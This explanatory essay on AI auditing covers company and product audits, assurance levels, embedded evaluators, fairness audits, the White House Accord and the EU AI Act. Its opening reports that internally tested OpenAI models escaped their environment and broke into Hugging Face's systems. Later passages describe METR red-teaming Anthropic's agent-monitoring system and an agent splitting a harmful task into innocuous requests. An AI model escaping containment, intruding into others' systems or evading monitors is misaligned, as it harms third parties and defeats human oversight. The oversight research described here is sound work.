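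The first such error is to judge a company by its safest system. A developer may have a public chatbot with strict filters, early versions for business partners, and internal tools with far broader permissions. An auditor who tests only the chatbot learns little about the others. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered that environment.

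Settings can also change after the audit. Suppose a filter blocks any request it rates above 0.5 for danger. Customers complain about needless refusals, so the developer raises the limit to 0.8. The model is unchanged since the audit, but requests rated between 0.5 and 0.8 now reach it.

Safe parts can form an unsafe system, just as two hiring stages can each have an acceptable impact ratio but an unacceptable one when combined. A model might refuse to help someone break into a network, but an agent built on it could split the job into small requests that each look harmless in a separate chat. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system safe even when its model is risky.

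The fourth error is to mistake a secure product for a secure company. A developer might check every customer's identity and limit how fast they can send requests, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

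Not all four errors require an audit of the whole company. A product auditor can deal with the second and third by recording the settings, testing the assembled system and repeating the audit after each change. The first and fourth are better reasons to audit the company, because a product auditor has no reason to look for an unreleased model or an exposed server. The argument rests on examples, not on a count of how often audits go wrong in these ways, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research.

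An audit of the whole company would examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Examining the hardware can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. If a developer's declared training runs and services account for only 80% of the computing power it used, the auditor can ask what the other 20% was for. Governance includes who can delay a release and whether staff feel able to report a problem.

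### Four levels of assurance

Few auditors could examine all of that at once, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
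| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
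| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 it described the top two levels as not yet feasible.

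The proposal's recommended minimum, a level 1 audit, typically covers one system, and its conclusions about the company extend only to how the company handled that system. It can therefore miss most of the errors that justify auditing the company. The labels are still useful, because a customer who reads "level 1" knows not to treat the result as a judgement of the company as a whole.

### The first assessments from inside

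*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent assessments that went further inside a company than most outside tests, which usually reach a model only over the internet. In one of them, in March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. An auditor of Anthropic's public products would have had no access to that system. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

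In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, working on site for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. On-site access is therefore not enough if the company still decides what auditors can examine.

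Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings it merely disliked. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. The two pilots are good evidence that outsiders can find faults this way, but they covered too little of either company to support conclusions about the company as a whole.

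### The people and institutions around a system

In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) ask whether an audit concerns an abstract algorithm or an organisation that uses one. They use the example of a perfectly balanced coin, which can still produce unfair results if the person tossing it cheats. One auditor might test only the coin and another might also watch the person tossing it, but neither audit would settle whether anyone should make the decision by tossing a coin.

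The *Gender Shades* study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested only the software. It found that three commercial face-classification programs made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Two companies accepted the results and promised improvements, and a later audit found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems from the first study. The first audit succeeded by its own criterion, but critics of police surveillance did not want more accurate face recognition in neighbourhoods they thought the police already watched too closely.

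ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined the setting of use as well as the software when it investigated COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its best-known finding was that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that this was the wrong measure, and researchers have argued about it ever since. ProPublica's reporters also studied how one Florida county used the scores, and made two findings that do not depend on which definition of fairness is right: the criminal records fed into the software contained mistakes, and judges interpreted scores differently in different contexts.

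Staff can also make a system's results fairer. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an independent analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9% by considering the whole case and allowing for the algorithm's limitations. An audit of the algorithm alone would have overstated the disparity that families faced.

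The same could happen with the hiring product. Suppose two regional offices of the retail chain each receive applications from 250 men and 200 women, and the product passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women in both. Recruiters can still advance applicants whom the product rejected.

| | Men who meet a recruiter | Women who meet a recruiter | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product alone | 100 (40%) | 60 (30%) | 0.75 |
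| Office A rescues 4 men and 20 women | 104 (41.6%) | 80 (40%) | 0.96 |
| Office B rescues 25 men and no women | 125 (50%) | 60 (30%) | 0.60 |

The two offices use the same software and cut-off, and the scores are the same. An auditor needs the recruiters' decisions to tell the offices apart, and would have to visit both or ask both for their records.

An audit sometimes has to cover more than one organisation. *Data Patching* (2026) examines public services in which one institution's decision depends on documents and records from others, even where no AI is involved. If a tax office sends the wrong income to a housing office, an auditor of the housing office may find that its staff followed every rule. To find the mistake, the auditor has to follow the applicant's case from one institution to the next.

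### An audit designed with Uber drivers

People inside a setting may also know what to measure. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) spent two years working with British Uber drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. UK data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange made requests for 258 drivers and obtained records of 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. The researchers could use data from Uber's own systems without the company's consent to an audit.

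The researchers discussed early charts with 15 drivers, which helped them choose what to measure. One question was what counts as working time. Uber pays drivers from the moment they accept a job until they drop off the passenger. An employment tribunal had ruled, and the UK Supreme Court agreed, that drivers are also working while they are logged in and available for a job. To take invented numbers, suppose a driver earns £120 in a 10-hour shift and spends 6 of those hours on jobs:

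pay per hour by Uber's definition = £120 ÷ 6 = £20

pay per hour by the tribunal's definition = £120 ÷ 10 = £12

An auditor who accepted the company's definition would not see the unpaid waiting.

Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023. Until then it had taken a fixed percentage of each fare, most recently 25%. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns and colleagues found that in the following year Uber's median share rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. Passengers paid more, while most drivers earned less per hour and waited longer between jobs. The drivers in the study were volunteers recruited through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. A before-and-after comparison also cannot fully separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes in the market.

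Some audits with affected people add less. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which 16 people from one conference looked for possible harms to queer communities in four kinds of AI system. Each group had 30 minutes, and nobody ran a technical audit of the same systems for comparison, so the workshop cannot show that such groups find harms that technical auditors miss. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that the process in Allegheny County had filtered out objections to the whole idea of the algorithm before the public took part.

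Geiger and colleagues would prefer audits to serve more as an open, continuing public argument about how institutions use algorithms than as a means of certification. That approach lets people object to a system that works as designed, but it may never produce a verdict that a court or regulator could enforce. The Uber study suggests a compromise, in which the people affected help choose the measure and the researchers then apply it to the records as they would any other measure.

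### Good procedures and bad products

An audit of a company's procedures has the same limit as a management-system certificate, because a company can follow a careful procedure and still sell a harmful product.

Supporters of company audits can reply that auditors can do more than review paperwork. At level 2, they would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that managers acted on the results. Evidence about procedures also indicates how the company will probably handle its next release, which product tests cannot show because that release does not exist yet. The reply works only if the auditor does test some products, because an organisational audit without any such tests is little more than a review of documents.

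Another objection is that a company can receive a favourable audit even though one of its products is harmful. Suppose a developer has 20 products and one is harmful. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance of missing the harmful one is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The auditor could reduce that chance by starting with the riskiest products, but would have to know which those were.

Better reporting would help more, such as giving a separate conclusion for each product and listing the products nobody tested. In the EU's platform audits, the separate conclusions are more informative than the overall opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that auditors state what they assumed when they treated the parts they examined as representative of the company.

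### Access, cost and the small deployer

Companies have understandable reasons to keep auditors out. Someone who works inside a developer for months may see secrets unrelated to the audit, or find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they can take off site and make them wait before joining a competitor. They point out that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already accept inspectors on site. An audit that could never embarrass the company would be worth little, so these precautions address the worry about trade secrets better than the worry about lawsuits.

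Cost is a stronger objection for smaller organisations. A frontier developer can afford $1 million for an audit, but that could be more than the retail chain pays for the hiring product. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not cover companies that only use other companies' AI, and much of its argument does not apply to them. The chain has no secret models and no weights to steal, but its settings do change and it does combine tools.

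An audit of the chain could therefore be much smaller. The auditor would ask who may change the cut-off, how often recruiters overrule a score and for which applicants, and what happens when an applicant complains. If the chain keeps good records, this might take days instead of months.

The larger problem is the number of settings. Geiger and colleagues note that repeating ProPublica's study everywhere that courts use COMPAS would take a great deal of work. If 200 employers use the hiring product, there are at least 200 sets of recruiters to audit. A regulator could audit a sample of employers and add others where applicants complain, but a good result at one employer would be weak evidence about another.

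### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

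The accord has four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.

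The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

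No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

The auditor must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The December statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the purpose as "to monitor model safety". The first wording calls for an audit of the company's controls, while the second could mean testing the models themselves. Neither specifies how much access the auditor will have, which of a company's systems the audit must include or whether the results will be public.

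The criterion is also weak. "As intended" means as the company intended, so a company with modest controls could pass by operating them reliably. The deadlines make this worse, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. An auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but the published dates don't require the company to listen.

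Illinois has chosen a legal duty instead. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. The developer still writes much of the framework, but outsiders can read it and judge whether it is strict enough.

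## Dividing the work between general and sector-specific audits

An outside auditor who checks an AI developer's controls learns little about how a hospital or retail chain uses the developer's models, so someone else has to examine that. A common proposal is to use general-purpose audits for foundation models and sector-specific audits for the products built on them. A foundation model has no sector until somebody uses it, while a hiring or medical product falls under laws that already define many of the harms it could cause.

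### Whether the scope settles the unit

Existing schemes do not follow this pairing. US bank supervisors advise banks to validate their models, so a sector-specific scheme can examine models. The EU's platform audits apply the same duties to shops, social networks and search engines, and examine the whole service. These audits could also be considered sector-specific if online platforms count as an industry. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is a clearer example of a general-purpose audit, because it takes the same form in every industry, and it examines an organisation.

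Choosing between a general and a sector-specific audit therefore doesn't settle what to audit, but it does limit the criteria an auditor can use. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction. This means an auditor who examines only the model can say little about discrimination. A general audit of a language model could still establish how easily an attacker can extract personal data from it.

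A sector regulator could also test a foundation model. For example, a medical regulator might put clinical questions to a language model that hospitals use. But if five other regulators ran their own tests, all six would repeat the parts that aren't specific to any sector. Three mixed schemes have been proposed to share that work.

### Baseline plus

NTIA took the phrase "baseline plus" from a comment by Guardian Assembly, which wanted every model and application, in any sector, to meet a baseline standard of assurance, with further duties for the riskier ones. NTIA endorsed risk tiers of this kind and connected them to its preference for sector regulators backed by some cross-sector capacity. The regulators would set requirements for their own fields, and a body with wider expertise could give them technical and legal support.

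Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* lists what the cross-sector part would involve:

- a national registry of high-risk uses of AI;
- a database of AI incidents, and a registry of audits that companies can disclose;
- work on audit standards and the certification of auditors;
- review and certification of some high-risk systems or models before release;
- regular collection of evidence for the claims companies make about systems in use;
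- coordination with counterpart agencies.

The baseline for the hiring product might consist of registration, incident reports and a certified auditor. An employment regulator could add a test of impact ratios at the cut-off each employer uses. The scheme does not specify whether the auditor should examine the ranking model, the product or the software company.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), objected that the country should encourage businesses to hire more engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. They probably do, but they are a poor basis for dividing audit work, because a product's auditor cannot rely on a model audit that the developer decided not to have.

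From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation* argues that NTIA gave no reason to intervene between the training of a foundation model and the point just before users get it, and that the cost of duties at that stage would fall hardest on small developers. The hiring product is a counterexample to the first claim, because the software company adapted a language model at that stage with interviews that recruiters had scored, and could have taught it the recruiters' prejudices. The worry about cost is more persuasive, and is a reason to let small developers reuse other people's audits where they can.

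NTIA's recommendations are not binding, and a strong cross-sector regulator is unlikely for now because the White House opposes a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

### Hub and spoke

In the same consultation, Google DeepMind supported a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would issue guidance for every sector and sector regulators would oversee how companies use AI. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas", according to OnMSFT.

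NIST is not a regulator, so if the medical and banking regulators disagreed about how to test a language model, NIST could publish a method but could not make either of them use it. In a proposal to NTIA, researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago suggested a stronger hub, a "meta-agency" that would write baseline safety rules and lend its experts to other agencies.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google now proposes a different kind of hub for the most capable models: a frontier AI regulatory organisation that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Independent auditors would check every year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. Once the organisation had adopted technical standards, the auditors could test models against them. For applications of less capable models, Google would rely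 on existing law, amended where necessary.

This makes the hub responsible for the risks that sector regulators are least able to judge, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. But the new organisation would receive the audit reports in confidence, so the software company could not use them to decide what to test in its hiring product. Google wants to protect trade secrets and stop attackers from exploiting security findings. The organisation could do both and still publish a summary naming the version tested and its known weaknesses.

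### Three layers

Mökander and colleagues give the most detailed account of how audits of different units could fit together. Their proposal for large language models has three layers:

1. A **governance audit** examines the provider that develops the model, including its management, its procedures and who is responsible for what.
2. A **model audit** examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it.
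3. An **application audit** examines a product built on the model, both its intended purpose and its effects on people over time.

The three audits need different skills and access. A governance auditor needs to see internal documents and talk to staff. A model auditor needs access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's other processes. An application auditor can often work from queries and public documents, but usually needs to know the field. Mökander and colleagues therefore expect different organisations to do the work, and suggest adding the application audit of a medical product to the checks the product already has to pass.

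Each layer has to supply information to the others. In the table, the examples from the hiring product are invented.

| From | To | What it must pass on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Application auditor | The uses the provider allows and forbids | The licence forbids rejecting anyone without human review |
| Model audit | Application auditor | The model's known limits | The model often misreads transcripts of hesitant speech |
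| Application audit | Model's developer | Records of what happened in use | Applicants who stammer score 8 points lower |
| Application audit | Governance auditor | Problems the provider should have dealt with | The developer received that finding in March and has not acted |

The application auditor has to check that the product's designers allowed for the known limits, and the governance auditor that the provider has a way to learn from the results. The model auditor should also state the exact version audited.

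Mökander and colleagues recommend that model auditors assess characteristics that are "predictably transferable", meaning those that affect the products built on the model. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and the difficulty of extracting training data. Even these characteristics transfer imperfectly. For example, a high score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

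The proposal is a blueprint that leaves open who should conduct the audits and how to make anyone act on them. It also omits governance audits of the companies that build on a model, because there are so many such companies. In the hiring example, auditors would examine the software company's product but not how the company decides when to release a new version.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, also sets separate duties for models and for the systems built on them. The developer of a foundation model must document it for the authorities, tell companies that build on it what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act does not require the developer to hire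 an independent auditor. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

A system can count as "high-risk" if it serves a use the act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometrics, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under product law. High-risk systems must all meet common requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

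The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act from 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses except biometrics | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The developer may do so if it has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
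| Medical devices, lifts and most other regulated products | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires | 2 August 2028, through that law |

The outside assessors are "notified bodies", organisations that a national authority has approved for the task. For the listed uses other than biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", which involves no notified body. Under this procedure, the developer checks its own quality management system and examines its technical documentation against the requirements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

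A retail chain could therefore buy a hiring product in 2028 that complies with the act even though no outsider has examined it. New York requires an independent auditor for one narrow calculation, while the EU sets much broader requirements but lets the developer decide whether it has met them. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

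### The link with product law

For most regulated products, the general law's AI requirements become part of the assessment that the sector law already requires. The maker of a scan-reading program, for example, goes through the procedure for medical devices, and the assessor checks both the medical device requirements and the AI requirements. If a sector law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they follow official standards, they keep that option only if those standards also cover all the AI requirements.

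The Omnibus has also made the assessors' qualifications partly general and partly sector-specific. A body applying to assess AI must state its scope using codes for product type and technology. To assess the scan-reading program, it would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. This is a sensible answer to the dispute about whether auditors should be specialists or generalists, although a code is reliable only if the authority properly checks the body's competence. Bodies already approved under product law can assess the AI requirements in the meantime if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

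Other amendments give more weight to sector law. The European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where another product law protects people just as well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duty in the act. Colorado's general law similarly deferred to existing regulators.

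The AI Office supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the foundation model inside it, apart from exceptions such as regulated products. If OpenAI sold a hiring product based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that product. A national authority would supervise the invented software company's product, which uses the same model for the same purpose. The two authorities would need to share findings to avoid treating the products differently.

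### Why the rules are late

Assessors need standards, and most of them do not exist yet. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for foundation models. It points developers of these models to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

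Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for a different reason. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave Brussels more time.

The delay also affects products already on sale, because the high-risk rules will cover a system sold before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. The software company could therefore sell its present hiring product for years without assessing it, as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

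### How much work sharing saves

Suppose four foundation models support 60 products in six sectors. Each product uses one model, each model supports 15 products, and each model changes three times a year. Someone has to audit the model again after every change:

one shared audit per change = 4 × 3 = 12 a year

a separate audit of the model for every product = 60 × 3 = 180 a year

Sharing cuts the number of model audits by 93%. In an intermediate option, each sector audits each model once with its own questions. If every sector uses all four models, that takes 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 audits a year.

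However, a shared audit brings the full saving only if its findings about the model still hold inside the product. The audit might find that a model gives false answers to 4% of general questions. A hospital product that makes the model answer from approved documents might lower the rate to 1%, while a sales product that retrained it on advertising copy might raise it to 9%. Neither product's auditor could use the 4% figure unchanged.

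Suppose a full model audit takes 20 days, and a quick check of whether its findings hold in a product takes 5. The 12 shared audits then take 240 days, and the 180 checks take 900. Whenever a check fails, the product's auditor has to repeat the full 20-day audit.

total days = 240 + 900 + (share of checks that fail × 180 × 20)

| Share of checks that fail | Days with shared audits | Days with separate audits |
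|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,140 | 3,600 |
| 25% | 2,040 | 3,600 |
| 50% | 2,940 | 3,600 |
| 75% | 3,840 | 3,600 |

Sharing stops saving time when about 68% of the checks fail. Skipping the checks would cut the total to 240 days, but nobody would notice the sales product's 9%.

There is little evidence about the real share. Facchini found that the size of a model's bias could vary considerably between startup pitches, and a move from investing to hiring or medicine could change it more. The share probably also differs between findings. If an auditor has extracted a passport number from a model, every product built on that model should be checked for the same leak. A low average error rate is much less likely to hold for new users and questions.

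If the auditor of a shared model overlooks a fault, it will be missed in all 15 products, whereas one of 15 separate auditors might have caught it. Some of the time saved by sharing audits would be well used on a second, independent audit of each model.

### Relying on another auditor's work

A product's auditor who relies on a model audit needs to know what the model's auditor tested, on which version and under what conditions. A notified body's certificate comes close to providing this. Under Annex VII of the act, it must identify the system, give the conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity, and contain the information needed to evaluate compliance. But a product that its developer assessed under internal control has no such certificate, and foundation models do not need one either.

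Companies then depend on contracts. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the suppliers will provide. Companies that release components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a foundation model. Since the Omnibus, a supplier that breaks the rule can be fined. This helps, but a small software company has little bargaining power against a large model developer, and the two may disagree about how much information is necessary.

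The act has a larger gap for companies that find a new use for an existing system. Suppose the retail chain buys a program that summarises meetings and uses it to rank job applicants. This use makes the program a high-risk system, so the chain takes on the developer's duties, as Mills explains. The original developer normally has to help by supplying documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer will put such a clause in its standard terms. That is fair to a developer who never meant the program for hiring, but the chain would have to assess a system it cannot inspect, so it would be sensible to choose another product.

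Developers also need information from deployers. NTIA wanted deployers to report refinements and actual impacts so that developers could adjust their systems. But the retail chain has reasons not to report, because its records contain applicants' personal data and a report that the product disadvantages some applicants could be used against the chain in court. A regulator could reduce these risks by collecting the reports and sending developers only the overall patterns.

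Even with good contracts, each party may assume that another has run a test. The table shows a hypothetical division of work for the language model that scores interviews.

| Question | Model's auditor | Product's auditor | Retail chain's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker extract personal data from the model? | Tested it | Relied on the model's auditor | Relied on the product's auditor |
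| Do non-native speakers get lower scores for equally good answers? | Left it to the product's auditor | Relied on the model's auditor, whose report mentioned "bias tests" | Relied on the product's auditor |
| Do recruiters overrule low scores fairly? | Outside the audit | Outside the audit | Tested it |

Nobody examined the second question, and each of the three auditors could say it was someone else's responsibility. Similarly, two laboratories tested the DNA software but not the analyst's estimate that it depends on.

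Filling in such a table before the audits begin would take very little effort and would expose the gap. Each auditor would list the questions it plans to test, those it is leaving to others and the reports it is relying on. The body that orders the audits could then assign any question that no auditor plans to test. In a hub-and-spoke scheme, the hub could keep the list for each foundation model, and the sector regulators could add the questions for their own fields.

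The product's auditor should also repeat a sample of the earlier tests inside the product. A small sample can detect a large change in the failure rate but not a modest one. Suppose the model's auditor reported a failure rate of 2%, and the product's auditor runs 100 similar tests. Nine failures would be strong evidence that the earlier finding does not hold, because a true rate of 2% would produce that many in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples. Four failures would be weak evidence, since a rate of 2% produces four or more about one time in seven.

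It remains unclear who is responsible for a mistake. NTIA wrote that deciding how to allocate responsibility along the chain would need further work elsewhere. If the product's auditor could blame the model's auditor for any fault in the model, it would have little reason to run even the 100 tests. It would be better to hold each auditor responsible for its whole conclusion, including the parts that rely on someone else's report, and to let it recover the cost from an auditor whose report was wrong. Auditors would then charge more for conclusions they could not check, and some would refuse to give them.
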